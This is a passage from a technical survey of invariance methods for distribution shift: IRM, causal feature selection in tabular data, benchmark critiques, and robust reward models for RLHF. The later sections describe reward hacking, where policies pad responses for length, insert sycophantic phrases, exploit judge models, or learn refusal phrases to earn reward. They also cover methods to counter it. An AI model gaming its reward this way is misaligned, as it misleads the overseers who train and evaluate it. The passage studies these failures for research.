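At the training hospitals, the full method and ordinary training had nearly equal AUROC, at 0.867 and 0.865. The method therefore roughly halved the drop in AUROC at the new hospital. It also reduced calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.055 to 0.039. The benefits of the two terms overlap somewhat, since their separate AUROC gains of 0.012 and 0.015 add up to more than the joint gain of 0.023.

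These results come from one held-out hospital and have no error bars, so a different choice of hospital could change them. Zhang and Li say their method approximates label-conditioned invariance, but their adversary never receives the label and so enforces marginal invariance. Even a perfect predictor of death violates marginal invariance if death rates differ between hospitals.

Like the penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues rejected before arriving at IRMv1, the other penalty can grow as the representation uses less of a spurious feature. The improvement may be real, but the theory of conditional invariance doesn't explain it.

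A linear classifier correctly identified the hospital 72.1% of the time from the ordinary representation and 39.7% from the new one. Guessing among three equally common hospitals would be right 33% of the time. The new representation had lost most of the information about the hospital that a linear classifier could use, but a nonlinear classifier might still have found more.

### Causal features in tabular data

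When IRM performs worse than ERM, it may be because IRM failed to find the stable features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the features by hand. They studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, using tables whose columns have a clear meaning.

For each task, they used existing research to select features that almost certainly influence the label, and a larger set of "arguably causal" features. In predicting diabetes, for example, 4 of the 25 features counted as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The larger set had 17 features, including obesity and diet, which can affect diabetes but can also change after a diagnosis. Six others, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

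In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy, up to error bars, both inside and outside the training environments. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in the new environment than that of models using the causal features. The models using causal features had a smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

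The size of the advantage varied a lot. The plotted accuracies outside the training environments span only about one percentage point for diabetes and unemployment, but about twenty for income.

In two intensive-care tasks, Nastl and Hardt kept only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models almost always predicted the most common label. The poor results therefore partly reflect how little information these models had. But models with larger causal selections did not outperform models with all the features either. In all five tasks where some features were likely effects of the label, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment.

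On the eight tasks with enough training environments, neither IRM nor any of four related methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any variables in only one of six tasks.

The results were also robust to mistakes in classifying single features. The main exception was a task to predict whether a student answers a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new environment, even though that skill is clearly a cause of the outcome.

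Nastl and Hardt argue that real tabular datasets rarely meet the assumptions of the causal theorems, but they don't claim to have refuted the theorems. They also suggest that ordinary training does well because, if environments differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, the best classifier for one is also the best for the others.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the features labelled causal were among the least stable. In the income task, for instance, the relation between race and income changed considerably between environments, while many non-causal features had a nearly constant relation to income. They attribute this to features being wrongly labelled as causal or to unmeasured common causes. Another possible explanation is that the distribution of the other causes differed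 between environments, which can change the relation between one cause and the label.

They illustrate the point with a simulation, y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is the "causal" feature and r contains the other features. The sign s is 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in testing. Using all the features is better when s is 1 in testing, but using x alone is better when it is −1.

The formula also implies that, if x and r are independent and have mean zero, the extra squared error is proportional to (1 − s)² with all the features and to s² with x alone. Using x alone is therefore better only when s is below ½, meaning that the relation between r and the label has lost more than half its strength. The simulation illustrates stability more than causality, because its equation generates y from both x and r.

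### Using the environment instead of hiding it

Invariance may also fail because the environment affects the label directly. If two hospitals diagnose pneumonia by different criteria, the same X-ray can receive different labels, and in general no representation of the image can satisfy predictive invariance.

*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) includes this effect in the model. For a yes-or-no label, the log-odds in environment e equal an environment effect γₑ plus a score computed from the input. The effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance learned from the training environments. During training, they can account for differences between hospitals that the representation would otherwise have to capture.

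For a new hospital, γₑ is unknown, so the method averages the prediction over the distribution of γₑ. If the score is 2 and γₑ has a standard deviation of 1.5, averaging lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to about 0.81. Because the distribution is symmetric, averaging in a binary task changes only the confidence and never the more likely label, so any gain in accuracy has to come from a better representation.

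Slavutsky and Blei report that this approach outperforms invariance methods across a range of tasks. It aims for low average risk over environments like those in training, whereas IRM is meant to protect against the worst one. It also assumes that the inputs are independent of γₑ, an assumption that fails if hospitals with stricter criteria also see different patients.

A different approach is to work out which training environments the target environment resembles. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, learn two representations. One is for predicting the label, and an adversary removes information about the environment from it. The other keeps that information as "style". The method fits a separate classifier for each training environment, then combines them according to how close each environment's style is to that of the target environment.

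The weights are proportional to e^(−d/τ), where d is the distance in style and τ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. With τ = 0.2 and distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the three classifiers get weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.01. Predictions for images from a wildlife camera in a cloudy forest would therefore depend mostly on classifiers from similar forests.

Unlike IRM, the approach needs unlabelled target inputs. It also assumes that environments with similar styles have similar relations between features and labels. Even if this assumption holds, the approach needs many environments. If style varies in three independent ways, halving one term of the error bound takes eight times as many environments. Jiang and colleagues report gains in accuracy on satellite images and wildlife photographs.

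### Is the goal wrong, or are the tests?

One reading of these results is that invariance is the wrong goal for most real shifts. A relation can remain useful without being causal, and Nastl and Hardt found that even effects of the label helped in new environments. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that preparing for the worst case makes predictors too cautious. They instead minimise the level of risk that a predictor should stay below in a chosen share of environments, such as 90%. This makes sense if future environments resemble a random draw from the same population as the training ones, but it protects less against a rare environment where a relation reverses.

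The other interpretation is that benchmarks rarely contain the reversed correlations that invariance methods are meant to handle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves noted that, outside Colored MNIST, the environments in DomainBed change the images but probably not the relation between image and label. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly says that the test images in a satellite benchmark come from later years but do not reverse the correlations in the training data.

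*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) criticises benchmarks that show "accuracy on the line", meaning that models that are more accurate on the training distribution also tend to be more accurate in new environments. A feature whose strong correlation with the label reverses in new environments should break this pattern, because relying on it raises accuracy on the training distribution and lowers it in those environments. The paper concludes that benchmarks with the pattern lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derive conditions for a suitable test, which require the spurious correlation to reverse or become sufficiently noisy.

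Averages can also hide reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples in which accuracy on the line breaks down, and found groups whose examples share recognisable features. A search can always find some unusual examples by chance, so the shared features are important evidence that these groups reflect real weaknesses.

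Choosing only benchmarks with reversals would create the opposite bias by favouring invariance methods without showing that reversals are common. Even strong reversals don't guarantee that these methods work well. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted spurious correlations in medical data and found significant gains over ERM only when the correlations were extreme. Even then, the methods did much worse than an ideal model that ignored the planted feature.

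Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariance methods perform worse than ERM. The training environments may not be sufficient to identify which features are invariant, or the invariant features may not be predictive enough in the actual target environment. To distinguish between these reasons, a test needs a reference predictor known to use only stable features.

Paired data could provide a reference model. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the same object under two conditions, such as X-raying one patient on two machines, and requiring the model to make the same prediction for both. In their theory, each ideal pair can remove one spurious feature. A researcher could train a reference model this way and compare it with ERM and an invariance method at a new hospital.

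| Result at the new hospital | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| ERM beats the reference | Ignoring unstable features was the wrong goal for this shift |
| The reference beats ERM, and the invariance method matches the reference | Invariance was the right goal, and the method achieved it |
| The reference beats ERM, but the invariance method does not | Invariance was the right goal, but the method failed to achieve it |

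The pairs would have to cover the ways hospitals really differ, or the reference could keep some unstable features. A test at one hospital would also settle the question only for that hospital's shift. To find out how common each result is, researchers would need to repeat the comparison at many hospitals chosen before anyone knew whether the correlations had reversed there.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that the huge web collections used to train models may already include the styles that image benchmarks treat as new. If the pretraining data include many sketches, holding out the sketches in PACS no longer tests how a model handles an unfamiliar environment, whichever objective is used afterwards.

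## Trials in language models and reward models

A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people preferred. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores.

The usual training loss sets the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores. If people often choose the longer response, the reward model can learn to score length instead of quality. Suppose it gives half a point for every 100 words. A policy can then gain two points by adding 400 words of filler, and the reward model will predict that people prefer the padded version 88% of the time. Exploiting the reward in this way is called reward hacking, and a policy can do the same with a reward for agreement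 or a confident style.

With a reward model, training the policy causes the distribution shift, whereas in the hospital and wildlife-camera examples the shift came from outside. Length may correlate with quality in the responses that people compared, but it no longer does once the policy has learned to pad its responses.

### A penalty on named attributes

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask the developer to name an attribute that should not affect the reward. They sort responses by that attribute into bins, such as ranges of length, and penalise the kernel distance between the reward distributions of every pair of bins. The bins serve as the environments. The researchers tested four attributes: an agreeing phrase, length, the topic of a review and the demographic group mentioned in a text.

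The unconditional penalty compares all responses, which enforces marginal invariance. The conditional version enforces label-conditioned invariance by comparing preferred responses only with other preferred ones, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

In the sycophancy experiment, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. A reward model that judged only quality would therefore give higher scores, on average, to responses with the phrase. The unconditional penalty would discourage this correct result, but the conditional one would not. The table compares policies trained with each reward model. The accuracies are averages over three topics, for reviews that mention the topic.

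| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 responses contain the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Discrimination score, explicit questions | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Discrimination score, implicit questions | 0.224 | 0.107 | 0.158 |
| Sentiment accuracy, Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment accuracy, IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
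| Sentiment accuracy, Amazon | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

The first row exaggerates the improvement, because a prompt counts only if the phrase appears in all 50 sampled responses. If the policy used the phrase equally often for every prompt, a result of 19.8% would mean that about 97% of its responses still contained it. The answers suggested in the prompts are also correct, so "Yes, you are right" is true, and the experiment measures a verbal habit rather than a willingness to endorse false beliefs.

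In the length trials, policies trained with either penalty generally had better win rates than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Stronger penalties also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, which is an improvement only up to a point, because a reward independent of length would not favour short responses either.

The discrimination score measures how much a person's age, race or gender changes the policy's decisions. Both penalties lowered the average score, but the conditional penalty raised the score for gender in implicit questions from 0.181 to 0.264. GPT-4 evaluations showed little change in the general quality of the responses.

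The conditional penalty hurt accuracy most clearly on IMDB, bringing it close to the 50% expected from guessing. It also reduced the average size of the topic bias from 18.2 to 6.2 points, but random guessing would also remove that bias. Neither version was consistently better, and Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off to future work.

### An adversary for a new language or task

A developer may have human preference labels for English answers but only unlabelled prompts and responses in Korean. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model for both languages using a method called DIAL. Its adversary, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the English and Korean embeddings, which is the smallest average distance the embeddings would have to move for the two distributions to match.

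The critic assigns each embedding a number and is trained to make the source average exceed the target average by as much as possible. A penalty keeps the critic's slope near 1, so that it cannot widen the gap by multiplying its outputs. If all the source embeddings lie at 5 on a line and all the target embeddings at 0, the largest gap is 5. If the source embeddings move to 0.5, the gap falls to 0.5. A discriminator could separate source from target perfectly in both cases and would provide little gradient, whereas the critic's gap shrinks as the embeddings move closer. The language model is trained to reduce this gap while a separate output learns the reward from the source preferences.

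DIAL raised average accuracy across three languages and three Reddit forums from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as training on labelled preferences in the target language. Moving from fragments of student essays to whole essays was harder. DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, but a simpler baseline reached 0.562 and training on target labels reached 0.855.

Wu and Choudhury also planted a spurious reward. Each prompt lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the correct answer is the odd one out. If the source lists each contain four fruits, the rule "choose whatever is not a fruit" is always right in training. On lists of four snacks and one other food, it would be right only 15% of the time, because it always fails when the other food is a fruit and amounts to a random guess among the five items when it is not.

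Unlabelled target lists can expose this rule if the data include all five candidate answers, because 20% of candidates are not fruit in the source lists, compared with 95% in the snack lists. The feature "odd one out" applies to 20% of candidates in both, so matching the distributions favours that feature. Across 20 pairs of categories, DIAL raised average accuracy from 31.8% to 55.9% and improved every pair. The baseline had probably already learned part of the correct rule, since its 31.8% accuracy is well above 15%.

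The critic never receives target labels, so it enforces marginal invariance and cannot rule out label flipping. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the model could align the embeddings of fruit and vegetables and still learn "not fruit".

They also state that the target error is at most the source error plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance between source and target, where K is the steepest slope of the learned reward. The distance is measured on the original prompts and responses, not their embeddings, so training the embeddings cannot reduce it.

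The bound can also fail because it places no limit on how abruptly the true reward changes. Suppose two source responses lie at 0 and 1 on a line, two target responses lie at 0.01 and 1.01, and the learned reward is five times the position. If people prefer the response at 1 in the source and the one at 0.01 in the target, the bound on the target error is 3.2%, but the actual error is 99.3%.

In another experiment, Wu and Choudhury treated the policy's latest responses as the target and adapted the reward model to them after every round of training. The policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts about when to refuse a request. This method addresses the shift that the policy creates, but the experiment used only one small dataset.

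### Protecting the reliable context

In safety training, a policy should treat a harmful request the same way however the user words it. Some versions of a request, such as multiple-choice questions, have answers that a program can check. Others, such as role-play prompts, need a judge model, whose scores the policy can exploit. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the checkable versions anchors and the others open variants.

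V-REx, the penalty on the variance of risk, treats both kinds alike. With risks R_a for the anchor and R_o for the open variant, the objective is:

½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)².

Suppose R_a is 0.1, R_o is 0.5 and λ is 10. The objective is then 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If the anchor's risk rises to 0.4 and the open variant's risk stays at 0.5, the objective falls to 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475, so the penalty rewards the policy for getting worse at the task it could do.

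Wang and colleagues prove that if λ exceeds 1 divided by the gap in risk, here 2.5, and the gradients of the two risks do not lie along the same line, some small change to the parameters lowers the objective while raising the anchor's risk. The theorem does not establish that training will follow this change.

Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) penalises the squared gap between the open variant's reward and the anchor's, (R_o − R_a)², but treats R_a as a constant when computing the gradient. The penalty therefore pushes only R_o towards R_a, though the update can still change R_a because both contexts share the same parameters. When R_o exceeds R_a, AIR lowers it, on the assumption that the excess comes from exploiting the judge. This correction does harm if the open variant is just easier.

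One trial used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, to train a 14-billion-parameter model on safety, moral and mathematical prompts. Group accuracy is the share of requests for which the model handled every version correctly. The new prompts were generated with different models and procedures.

| Group accuracy | GRPO | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with AIR |
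|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar prompts | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety, new prompts | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral, familiar prompts | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Moral, new prompts | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Maths, familiar prompts | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Maths, new prompts | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

On average, AIR added 12.7 percentage points on familiar prompts and 33.5 on new ones. V-REx hurt performance most in safety and moral reasoning, where open variants depend on a judge, and little in maths, where a program can check most answers. This pattern fits the theorem, but group accuracy combines anchors with open variants, so the results do not directly show that performance on the anchors got worse. With a second reinforcement learning method, AIR lowered group accuracy on new maths prompts from 54.9% to 51.3%.

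In a stress test, Wang and colleagues rewarded open responses merely for containing refusal phrases such as "I am sorry". Policies with and without AIR both learned to earn this reward, but only the policy with AIR also learned to respond safely, according to a separate judge.

### Reward models without a list of attributes

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to the kernel penalty because a developer can't list every attribute that a policy might exploit. They propose CausalRM, which splits the embedding into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part. The reward depends only on the causal part. An adversary tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and gradient reversal removes the information it uses. A further term requires the two parts together to preserve the original embedding.

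This adversary does not remove spurious features from the reward. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the adversary can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. Because the embedding must be preserved, length then tends to stay in the causal part, where it can affect the reward. CausalRM also limits how much information the causal part holds, but such a limit discards weak predictors, which are not necessarily the spurious ones. Yang and colleagues report more accurate rewards, better policies and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy, but their adversary is unlikely to be the reason for these improvements.

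*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, which changes the training data and doesn't use an adversary. A language model first lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse. Each answer and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

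A rewrite that makes an answer clearer can also change its style, for example by making it longer. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, which match two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer helps with that question, so their differences should not affect the reward. The loss for these pairs is lowest when the two scores are equal. However, the reward model could learn to give equal scores only when the question is unrelated, and still reward style when the answers are relevant.

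A 9-billion-parameter reward model that compares answers in pairs reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when trained with Crome, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. When the same model scored each answer separately, Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% compared with 69.2%).

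Srivastava and colleagues also tested 23 transformations that should not affect quality, such as paraphrasing and adding irrelevant text or code. Crome beat RRM on 21 of them. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to its accuracy on the original questions, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of its advantage comes from higher accuracy on the original questions.

### Image-text models and IRM

In *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) continue training CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. They remove words about the environment, such as "sketch" or "in the forest", from the training captions and argue that the resulting objective is equivalent to IRM.

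The proof does not establish this, because IRM requires one final predictor that is optimal in every environment, while the proof uses a separate predictor for each and then assumes that they have a common solution. The proof also assumes that the risk can reach zero in every environment. Any predictor with zero risk in every training environment satisfies IRM's constraint, even one that has memorised the cows on beaches, so the constraint no longer separates stable features from spurious ones.

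The experiments offer little more support. Chen and colleagues start their list of environment words with the style labels of the test benchmarks, so training removes the words that describe the test shifts. Their results table gives plain CLIP an average of 83.4%, just below the 83.6% for their smaller model, but CLIP's five scores average 84.4%. A version of their model with a larger image network averages 88.0%, but the table does not give the size of plain CLIP's network, so a difference in size may account for this gain.

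Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models* that, under their causal model, a linear map can extract the invariant factors from CLIP's embeddings. They also give a condition for low out-of-distribution risk. Estimating the map requires data from interventions.

### Shifts that the developer did not name

Most of the reward and safety studies test the same kind of change that they addressed in training.

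| Method | What the developer specifies | Tested on other shifts? | What the theory shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel penalty | The irrelevant attribute | No: each bias test measures the penalised attribute | Independence is necessary for an unaffected reward, but not sufficient |
| DIAL | The target, through unlabelled examples | No: the test data come from that target | The stated bound needs a further assumption |
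| AIR | Versions of each request, and which are reliable | Partly: new prompts in the same three subjects | The penalty's gradient does not act on the anchor's risk |
| CausalRM | No attributes | Yes: other maths and dialogue benchmarks | A bound on part of the training objective, not on the error |
| Crome | Attributes of quality, listed by a language model | Yes: 23 transformations not used in training | The true reward can be recovered in an idealised model |

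None of these results guarantees a low error under a shift that was not specified in advance. Crome's theorem comes closest, because its error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. Going from a thousand spurious attributes to a million would raise that term by about 40%. But the theorem assumes perfect rewrites and a simple true reward. It also assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one, which rules out cases where making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

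A fixed benchmark also does not test the reward model against a policy that searches for errors in it. Srivastava and colleagues come closer to this by generating up to 32 responses per prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than RRM's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%, with the rest tied. Reinforcement learning can search much further than 32 samples, so a harder test would be to train a policy against the corrected reward model for a long time, then ask people what its highest-scoring responses have in common.
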